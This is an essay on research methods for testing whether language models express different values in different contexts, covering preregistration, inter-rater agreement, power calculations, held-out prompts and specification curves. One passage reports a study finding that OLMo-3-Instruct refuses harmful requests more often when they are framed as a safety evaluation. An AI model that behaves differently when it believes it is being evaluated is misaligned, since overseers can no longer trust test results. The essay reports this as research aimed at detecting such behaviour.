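The template has no specific field for contexts, so a researcher could complete it without saying which prompts belong to the same context. A claim about contexts also needs a written rule that someone outside the project could use to classify a prompt nobody has run yet.

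"Informal prompts" is a poor rule for assigning prompts to a context, because two people could easily disagree about whether it includes a podcast script with a multiple-choice quiz in the middle. "Prompts that ask for text to be spoken aloud" is better because it includes the podcast script, and people can apply it without seeing the model's answer. The rule should also deal with prompts that fit both contexts or neither, preferably by excluding them before the model is run.

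*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), a preregistered study of moral reasoning in several languages, defines its conditions clearly enough that a reader could sort most new dilemmas into them. Its "explicit" prompts name a failing institution, "ambiguous" prompts describe the same situations without naming the failure, and "control" prompts describe personal dilemmas that don't involve institutions.

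Researchers can test a rule by having two people apply it separately. Some agreement will occur by chance, so the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of prompts on which the two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by guessing. With two equally common contexts, p_e is 0.5. κ is then 0.72 if the two people agree on 43 of 50 prompts and 0.68 if they agree on 42. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* registered a minimum of 0.70 for agreement between the two AI judges in its first experiment, and the same threshold could apply to sorting prompts.

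Agreement can be much higher when the text states the relevant feature. Wu and Shi wrote 280 short texts, each giving a person's motive in one sentence. Three volunteers who had no other part in the study sorted the texts into four motives or "cannot tell". They matched the intended label in 98 per cent of judgements, with a κ of 0.97.

Two people would agree perfectly on which prompts have an even number of words, so that rule is reliable, but it is a bad rule for separating contexts. The registration should therefore give a reason why the model might answer differently in the two contexts, as Broome's rule about preferences would require.

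### A sample registration

In the example below, the claim is that an imaginary model supports a higher inheritance tax less often in public writing than in private writing.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Contexts | Public: the prompt asks for a text that people other than the user will read or hear. Private: the prompt asks for a text that only the user will read. Leave out prompts that fit both or neither. |
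| Reason and direction | A writer may hold back on a disputed tax in front of an audience. The model should therefore support the tax less often in public writing. |
| Check on the rule | Two people who have seen no answers sort all the prompts from the definitions above. If κ is below 0.70, rewrite the rule and register again before running anything. |
| Prompts | 28 for each context, in a fixed order, with the full text attached. Use the first 24 that both people place in the intended context. All ask for about 200 words. |
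| Format | In each context, half of the prompts used require a last line that says "for" or "against". The other half don't. |
| Model | ExampleLM 2, version of 5 January 2027, temperature 1, no hidden instructions, 20 runs per prompt, all within one week. |
| Pilot | Nine wordings of six prompts on the same model. Support was about 20 points lower in public writing. None of these prompts appears in the main set. |
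| Scoring | A judge model, with version and instructions attached, labels each text "for", "against" or "neither" without seeing the prompt. Refusals count as "neither". Retry only after a connection error. |
| Outcome | The share of each prompt's 20 replies labelled "for". |
| Test | Compare the 24 public shares with the 24 private shares in a two-sided t-test at the 5 per cent level. |
| What counts as support | A significant gap in the predicted direction, with the same direction in both formats. |
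| Exploratory | Everything else, including differences between speeches, letters and newspaper columns. |

The format entry helps distinguish an effect of context from an artefact of the prompt format. If the required last line caused the whole gap, the half of the prompts without it would have no real gap, and the direction of any difference observed there would be due to chance. A true claim will usually pass this check. If the real gap is 15 points in both formats, both halves will show it in the right direction about 95 per cent of the time, under the assumptions in the next calculation.

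A nonsignificant result would leave the claim unsupported, but it wouldn't show that the model treats public and private writing alike. A researcher who wanted to claim that would need to register a margin, as for any other claim of stability.

### How many prompts

The number 24 comes from a power calculation. Power is the chance of getting a significant result if the effect is real, and researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. The number of prompts needed in each context is roughly

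n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

Here *d* is the gap the researcher wants to detect, and *s* is the standard deviation of the prompts' observed agreement rates within a context. The figure 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and 0.84 is the point on a standard bell curve with 80 per cent of the area below it.

Suppose that the gap is 15 points and that the prompts' true rates also vary by 15 points around an average near 50 per cent. With 20 runs per prompt, random sampling raises *s* to 18.4 points, and the formula gives

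n = 15.7 × 0.184² / 0.15² = 23.6

or 24 prompts per context. With unlimited runs, *s* can't fall below 15 points, because the prompts really do differ. The researcher would still need about 16 prompts per context.

| Runs per prompt | Prompts per context | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | 350 |
| 5 | 48 | 480 |
| 20 | 24 | 960 |
| 100 | 18 | 3,600 |
| Unlimited | 16 | – |

With five prompts per context, as in the ten-prompt example, a study would detect a real 15-point gap only about a quarter of the time. In the table, the design with the fewest total runs uses many prompts once each. But writing and sorting 350 prompts takes more work than writing 48, so 20 runs per prompt is a reasonable compromise. Going from 20 runs to 100 saves only six prompts per context.

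These figures are approximate. A t-test estimates the spread from the data, so it needs one or two more prompts per context. The assumed spread matters much more. If the true rates vary by 25 points instead of 15, the researcher needs about 50 prompts per context with 20 runs each. The pilot should provide an estimate of the spread, though it will be rough if based on only a few prompts.

A very large data set can contain few independent cases. *Framing the Narrative* collected between 273,000 and 313,000 usable replies per model in its test of user descriptions, but these came from 2,700 descriptions and 116 questions. When the researchers accounted for the repeated descriptions and questions, the standard errors of the ideology effects grew by a factor of 8 to 19. Those effects were large enough to remain significant, but 28 of the 176 estimated effects of user characteristics, mostly effects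 of race, were no longer significant.

### Registrations so far

Several critics of existing methods have called for preregistration. Khan and colleagues recommend it to guard against cherry-picking, and also recommend that researchers deliberately try to break an evaluation. Himmelreich puts preregistration first among six lessons from the trolley experiments, and admits that those experiments were not preregistered either.

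Hung wrote down part of the plan in advance, saving four predictions and four rules of analysis in the project's repository, which holds its code and change history, before the main run began on 12 August 2026. Hung also stated what result would count against each prediction. The main prediction was that the instrument would account for more of the differences between models than it did in simulated data with no instrument effect. Hung committed to reporting a null result if the figure fell within the simulated range. The observed figure was far above that range.

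Another prediction, that every pair of instruments would correlate positively, failed. Hung had written a rule for that case, which was to keep coding errors separate from real disagreements. Hung also listed a research question that the finished paper doesn't answer, although the data for it exist. Without the list, nobody outside the project would know that this analysis was missing.

Hung states that these records are not a public preregistration. The difference matters because the owner of a repository can usually rewrite its history, whereas an outside registry keeps its own dated copy. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) combines the two approaches. It placed three versions of its registration in the public archive Zenodo, with codes identifying the exact state of the files, and declared the third version binding. Changing a plan does no harm if every version stays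 visible and the binding one predates the data.

Wu and Shi preregistered their work twice. Earlier work had found that language models attribute less malice to a whistleblower than people do. A model might represent little malice internally, or it might represent malice but leave it out of its answer. To find out which, Wu and Shi compared the model's ratings with readings of its internal activity. In their first registration, they predicted that the internal signs of one hostile motive, the wish to harm a colleague, would be stronger than the rating. The data didn't support this prediction, and Wu and Shi had changed several parts of the method, some after a first analysis.

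They then treated the improved method as a pilot and registered again on 23 October 2026, covering four motives, the rule for deciding between the explanations, the exclusions and a list of exploratory analyses. They froze the analysis code and ran the model, Gemma 4 12B, with 200 new simulated respondents in each condition. In the conditions used to decide between the explanations, ratings of selfish and hostile motives did not differ significantly from the internal readings, while ratings of duty and concern for others exceeded them.

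This is good practice, but the confirmatory run was a weaker test than it sounds. The new respondents differed from the old ones only in details such as age, gender and student status, which barely affected the ratings. Wu and Shi also read the probabilities directly instead of randomly sampling answers. The confirmatory results matched the pilot to within 0.02, on a scale where 1 is the distance between texts that state a motive and texts that state its opposite. The second registration shows that they didn't adjust the analysis to suit the new data, but it provides little evidence about whether the finding holds for other stories. New stories would have been a much riskier test.

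Their rule for concluding "no difference" is also weak. It required only that the uncertainty intervals in both deciding conditions include zero, so a very imprecise measurement would have passed. The actual intervals for the hostile motive, −0.12 to 0.06 and −0.15 to 0.06, are narrow enough to rule out much suppression, but registering the largest difference that would still count as none would have made the test clearer.

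### Objections

The first objection to preregistration comes from *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023), which uses language models as stand-ins for people in economic experiments. Vaccaro reports their argument that preregistration works for traditional experiments because they are expensive, but brings little benefit when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost is the problem, because expense used to limit how many versions a researcher could try. Reanalysing published medical studies also costs very little, yet registering such reviews in advance now has wide support.

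Part of the disagreement comes from different aims. Horton and colleagues regard their simulations as closer to theory than to data, and they say they are not studying the models' own behaviour. A simulation suggests an idea, and an experiment on people then tests it. If the simulation is misleading, the experiment should reveal that. A claim about a model's own values has no such check unless someone designs one.

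Low costs are still useful because they let researchers test many variants of a question. Horton and colleagues asked whether it is fair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They repeated the question in ten other languages, in ten versions with different goods or events, and in ten versions that an AI had written to draw out different answers. A researcher can register a long list of variants like this in advance and run every one.

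A researcher can also search in private and register only the version that worked, which is a harder problem. Vaccaro answers that the pilot history makes this riskier, because the researcher would have to lie on a public record. The *Preregistration Template from AsPredicted.org* also includes a question about whether any data already exist and marks "yes" as a discouraged answer.

This reply is only partly convincing. In psychology, a researcher who registers after a secret search still has to recruit new people, and a fluke will probably disappear. A language model will give much the same answers to the same prompts, so the confirmatory run will succeed even if the claim is false for other prompts. The close match between Wu and Shi's two runs shows that honest disclosure doesn't solve this either. The remedy is to collect data that the researcher could not have searched, such as answers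 to prompts that someone else writes after the registration. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering for a model that comes later.

Some critics say that any single registered design is arbitrary, since thousands of other combinations of prompt, model and settings would have been just as reasonable. Vaccaro accepts this and suggests registering a set of combinations with a rule for summarising their results. This works well for formats, because a researcher can list most of the ways to order or label the options, but less well for contexts, because nobody can list every possible blog post. For contexts, the membership rule has to replace the list, and the prompts have to be a fair sample of what the rule covers.

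Preregistration might also discourage discoveries. Many of the findings about format came from people who noticed something odd, such as the effect of asking a model which item it would "put first". Vaccaro answers that researchers can still report such findings if they label them as exploratory. Wu and Shi did this with an experiment in which they altered the model's internal activity and raised its ratings of malice to the human level. It is still one of their most interesting results. Preregistration does take planning time, and researchers may have to report an analysis that they have since improved on. But they can depart from the registered plan if they say what changed and why.

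Vaccaro points out that published code reproduces the version of an experiment that worked and leaves out the prompts and settings that the researcher tried and dropped. Reviewers could look for alternatives themselves, but they rarely have the time or money. Many people in machine learning think publishing the code is enough because anyone can then rerun the experiment, but for commercial models even a rerun may give a different result, as Himmelreich's two sessions with GPT-4o showed.

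## Testing a context claim on new prompts and new models

Researchers can query a released language model in private before they register a study, so the registered run may only repeat what they have already seen. Machine-learning researchers guard against a similar problem by holding back a test set until the end, but Vaccaro notes that behavioural experiments on models often have no such safeguard.

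A context claim needs a test that the researcher couldn't have run beforehand. The test can use new prompts written by someone else or a model that hasn't been released yet. Alternatively, the researcher can run every reasonable version of the experiment and report all the results, which prevents selective reporting.

### New prompts for the same model

*Held-out prompts* are prompts that the researcher doesn't use until they have fixed the claim to be tested. Patterns that look convincing in a first batch of answers often fail on new ones, as Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*. AI agents used five existing methods to search for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. The agents decided for themselves which patterns were real. Madras and colleagues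 then tested each pattern with 100 new queries and estimated that between 40 and 95 per cent were false, depending on the search method.

When the agents used half of their queries for fresh tests and a statistical filter removed the weaker patterns, the share of false discoveries fell to about 10 per cent, which was the target, but the agents also made 36 per cent fewer true discoveries. Human researchers may be more careful than these agents, but they are also tempted to treat a few striking examples as a pattern.

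The filter is useful for anyone who finishes a pilot with several possible ways to split prompts into contexts. It gives each candidate an *e-value*, a number that averages at most 1 if there is no real difference, so a large value is evidence of one. With *K* candidates and a target false share of α, the researcher keeps the top *k* candidates, where *k* is the largest number for which

E₍ₖ₎ ≥ K / (α × k)

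Here E₍ₖ₎ is the *k*th largest e-value. With ten candidates and a target of 10 per cent, a split needs an e-value of at least 100 if it is the only one to pass, but at least 20 if five pass. The rule still works when candidates overlap, as "public writing" and "formal writing" would. But *K* has to count every candidate the researcher tested, including those that failed.

Suppose the claim is that a model supports an inheritance tax less often in public writing than in private writing, as in the sample registration. The researcher gives several people the definitions of the two contexts and asks them to write the new prompts. These people haven't seen any of the model's answers and don't know the predicted direction.

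It is better to have several people write the prompts than one, because a single writer's habits could create the gap or hide it. In *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* (2020), 15 research teams independently designed materials to test the same five hypotheses, and more than 15,000 people took part in the studies. For four of the five hypotheses, different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Even a varied set of writers can't represent every possible prompt, and Madras and colleagues warn that a pattern found with one way of generating prompts may not extend to others.

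Two other people then sort the prompts into contexts before any answers exist, so the answers can't bias them. The researcher publishes a *hash* of the sorted file, a short code computed from its contents that changes if even one character does. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) used hashes to show that its printed prompts matched the ones in its experiments. *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of models' internal activity, kept its data on 4,800 test cases sealed, checked the hashes and then analysed the data once, with no adjustments afterwards. A hash proves that the prompts haven't changed, but someone could have run them earlier, so it can't replace outside writers.

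Whoever scores the answers shouldn't know the context either. Burnat and Davidson (2026) took this precaution in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, which tests whether models behave differently when a request seems to be part of a safety evaluation. They put each request in three frames, presenting it as part of an evaluation, as a message from a live user or as a standalone request. They kept the rest of the prompt the same and removed the frame before a judge model read the reply. In a pilot with 20 requests, OLMo-3-Instruct refused 59.3 per cent of the time in the evaluation frame and 47.5 per cent in the standalone frame.

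Burnat and Davidson also wrote two paraphrases of each request. In a larger study, they plan to compare the effect of changing the frame with the effect of changing the paraphrase. If the two effects are equally large and equally erratic, the frame is no more a context than the paraphrase is.

### What would count against the split

The researcher should decide in advance which results would count against the split. The sample registration has a predicted gap of 15 points and 24 prompts in each context. The standard error of the gap is then about 5 points, so the 95 per cent interval extends roughly 10 points either way.

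If the new prompts produce a gap of 2 points, the interval runs from about −8 to 12. This counts against the claim because the interval excludes the predicted 15 points, though it still allows a gap of 10. A gap of 8 points would be inconclusive, since its interval includes both zero and 15. These calculations treat each prompt as a separate case. If the writers produce sets of near-copies, the researcher should average each set and count it once, as *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) did with its families of test items.

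The public/private split can also be the wrong explanation when the gap is large. Public writing tends to be formal, so the gap between public and private prompts might come from formality. To separate the two, the researcher can include prompts that request informal public writing, such as a post in a neighbourhood group chat, and formal private writing, such as a briefing note for the user's own files. If the model's answers vary with formality rather than with audience, "public" is the wrong label, even if the average gap is significant.

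### Registering for the next model

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes a protocol with four steps:

1. Finalise the prompts, settings and analysis on current models.
2. Preregister them, together with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model.

Registering a claim before the test model exists prevents researchers from searching through that model's answers for a context that supports the claim. The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether any new release qualifies, for example by company, price or minimum benchmark score. It should also set the rate of unusable answers at which the researcher moves on to the next eligible model. The wait is usually short, with a median of about ten days for a researcher who registered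 on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026.

The researchers tested the protocol on two labelling tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews was written by a person or by AI. The reviews date from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the researchers took the correct share of AI reviews to be zero. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and decided which of two consecutive days was lower in calories. The second day was lower about half the time. The researchers counted a result as manipulated if a model labelled at least 3 per cent of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day for at least 53 per cent of the pairs.

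One study ran 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in 11 configurations that varied in wording, examples, randomness settings and number of items per prompt. It checked whether each configuration that produced a manipulated result on one model also did so on the next.

| Task | Manipulated results, out of all usable ones | Failed to recur on the next model | Expected if successive models were unrelated |
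|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 of 197 | 17 of 23 (73.9%) | 88% |
| Food diaries | 44 of 184 | 32 of 44 (72.7%) | 76% |

The last column is the share of all usable results that stayed below the threshold. It shows that the protocol blocked about as many manipulated results in the food-diary task as it would have if each model's results were independent of the previous model's. Many of those results may have been due to chance, because a model that guessed at random would choose the second day for at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31 per cent of the time. Testing on a new set of diaries might have exposed them as well as testing on a new model.

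In the peer-review task, manipulated results recurred 26 per cent of the time, about twice the 12 per cent expected if the models were unrelated. The numbers are small, but some prompts seem to push several models the same way. Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, released one after another, all reached the threshold when a prompt contained ten reviews. The next-model protocol gives little protection against an artefact that many models share.

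The researchers also followed their own protocol, which they registered on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had produced manipulated results on the previous model, GPT-5.4, and six of them failed to do so on Grok. With only seven cases, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly 100%.

A researcher might try to beat the protocol by choosing the configuration that has worked best so far. When the researchers tested two such strategies on the retrospective data, at least 60 per cent of manipulated results still failed to recur. Waiting for a newer model without registering would protect much less against manipulation. Four of the six models released after the registration produced a manipulated result in at least one configuration, so someone free to search the configurations could have found one.

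### When a value fails to transfer

A failure to transfer was easy to interpret in these tasks because the correct answer was the same for every model. If GPT-5.4 finds AI-written reviews among human ones and Grok doesn't, GPT-5.4 is wrong. But if one model supports an inheritance tax less in public writing and another doesn't, the first result may have been an artefact, or the two models may really differ.

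Burnat and Davidson found that the evaluation frame had opposite effects on two versions of the same model. OLMo-3-Instruct complied with harmful requests 3.6 percentage points less often in the evaluation frame than in the live-user frame. The base version, from before alignment training, complied 5.7 points more often in the evaluation frame. Both figures are imprecise because they come from only 20 requests, but further training could plausibly reverse such an effect. A researcher who found the effect in one version and then tested the other would wrongly conclude that it had never existed.

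The next-model study checked that its protocol doesn't discard true findings. The researchers resampled the food diaries so that the second day really was lower in calories more often, and the next model detected the difference about as often as a second run of the same model did. This is reassuring for labelling tasks, where the effect is in the text that every model reads. But a value is a property of the model being tested, so the check doesn't show that the next model would share it.

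The ambiguity is easier to resolve if the researcher runs the same held-out prompts on both models.

| Original model | Next model | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | Gap | The difference extends beyond one model, though both may share an artefact |
| Gap | No gap | The difference is specific to the original model |
| No gap | Gap | The original claim fails, and the new model needs its own test |
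| No gap | No gap | The split fails for both models |

### Reporting every version

A researcher can use a *specification curve* to report every reasonable version of an experiment instead of defending one. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) introduced the method in *Specification Curve*. They first list every reasonable version of an analysis, meaning each one that fits the theory, is statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another. They then run all these versions, plot the results from lowest to highest, and mark which choices produced each result. Finally, they test whether the whole set of results could have arisen by chance.

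A reanalysis of a study that reported that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people found 1,728 reasonable ways to analyse the data. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates were in the direction the study had claimed, but only 37 analyses gave statistically significant support for the claim.

To test the curve as a whole, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffle the names among the hurricanes, rerun all 1,728 analyses, and repeat this many times. This shows what the curve would look like if names had no effect. For a context claim, a researcher could shuffle the context labels among the prompts, but the original labels must be assigned before the researcher sees the answers. If the researcher assigns them by sorting the prompts by score, as in the earlier ten-prompt example, the result will be significant (p = 0.008) for almost any set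 of answers.

Vaccaro's simulation of anchoring is a specification curve for language models. Its 2,430 versions combine nine models, three sets of opening instructions, three distances between the anchor and the true answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for handling outliers. The results ranged from strongly negative to above 1 on Vaccaro's index, where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

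Some of this wide range may reflect real differences, so it doesn't show that the measurements are unreliable. The nine models may differ in how prone they are to anchoring, and the distance of the anchor might also matter, though the rule for outliers shouldn't. A claim about one model concerns only 270 of the versions. *IPMAN* (2026), a study of how researchers display such analyses, reports that scholars tend to use them to see which choices matter rather than to find one combined estimate. That seems the right way to read Vaccaro's curve.

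For a context claim, each point on the curve should be the gap between the two contexts under one format. This separates the contexts, which the researcher is comparing, from the choice of format, which shouldn't matter. If one curve mixes contexts and formats, a true difference between contexts will look like instability.

### Why the set has to come first

A researcher who chooses the versions after seeing the results can produce a curve that looks reassuring. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with different assigned beliefs analysed the same survey data on immigration and welfare. They produced 4,392 versions that passed a methods review, some showing a positive effect and others a negative one. The agents favoured choices that fitted their beliefs, so a curve made only from the versions of agents assigned the same belief could have looked thorough and still been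 biased.

Simonsohn and colleagues, like Vaccaro, therefore suggest preregistering the whole set of versions. If there are too many to run, the researcher can register a random sample.

### Average, worst case and hierarchy

The rule for combining results depends on what the researcher wants to know. In the earlier example of five formats with gaps of 20, 18, 15, 12 and −5 points, the average describes the typical gap, while the worst case shows whether the gap holds in every format.

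A *hierarchical* summary treats the five formats as a sample from a larger group and estimates how much formats vary. This gives a range for a format that nobody has tried:

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the gaps, *n* is the number of formats and *t* is a multiplier that is larger for small samples. The calculation assumes that the researcher measured each gap precisely and that the gaps follow a bell curve. With five formats, a mean of 12, an *s* of 10 and a *t* of 2.78, the 95 per cent range for the gap in a sixth format is about −18 to 42 points. Because this range includes zero, five formats are too few to predict even the direction of the sixth gap with confidence.

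Worst-case figures get worse as more prompts are tested. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) scored Llama 2 70B on different paraphrases of the same tasks. The average worst score fell from 29.18 with one paraphrase to 9.38 with eleven, while the average best score rose to 54.86. Worst-case figures from two studies are comparable only if both studies used the same number of prompts and chose them in a similar way.

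*State of What Art?* (2024) recommends the best score across prompts to developers who will build a product around one prompt, and advises them to check that prompt on new examples. For a claim about values, the best score is roughly what a researcher would report after privately searching for the prompt that best supports the claim.

Running each prompt more times doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from differences between prompts, as *Beyond the Singular* (2025) shows for benchmark scores. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) shows the same for differences between models when results from several models are pooled. If the true gap has a standard deviation of 12 points across models, a study of four models estimates the average gap with a standard error of at least 6 points (12/√4), however many times it runs each model.

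### Which test for which claim

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that a claim should be no stronger than the checks behind it. They had models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or betray the other, and gave them the same description of a strategic player as prose, a bullet list or a table. One change of layout moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 76 percentage points but another model's by only 1, so a researcher who tested only the second model would have missed the effect on GPT-5.2.

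The table matches the tests to the claims they can support.

| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One model holds different values in two contexts | New prompts by outside writers, on the same model | The interval for the gap excludes the predicted size, or the gap follows a rival label |
| Language models in general show the difference | The same prompts on several later models | The gap is absent or reversed in most of them |
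| The difference survives every format on a list | A registered set of formats, judged by the worst case | The gap clearly disappears or reverses in any one of them |
| The difference is typical across those formats | The same set, judged by the average | The average gap is close to zero or reversed |
| The difference extends to untried formats | A varied sample of formats, with a hierarchical summary | The predicted range lies mostly around zero or below it |
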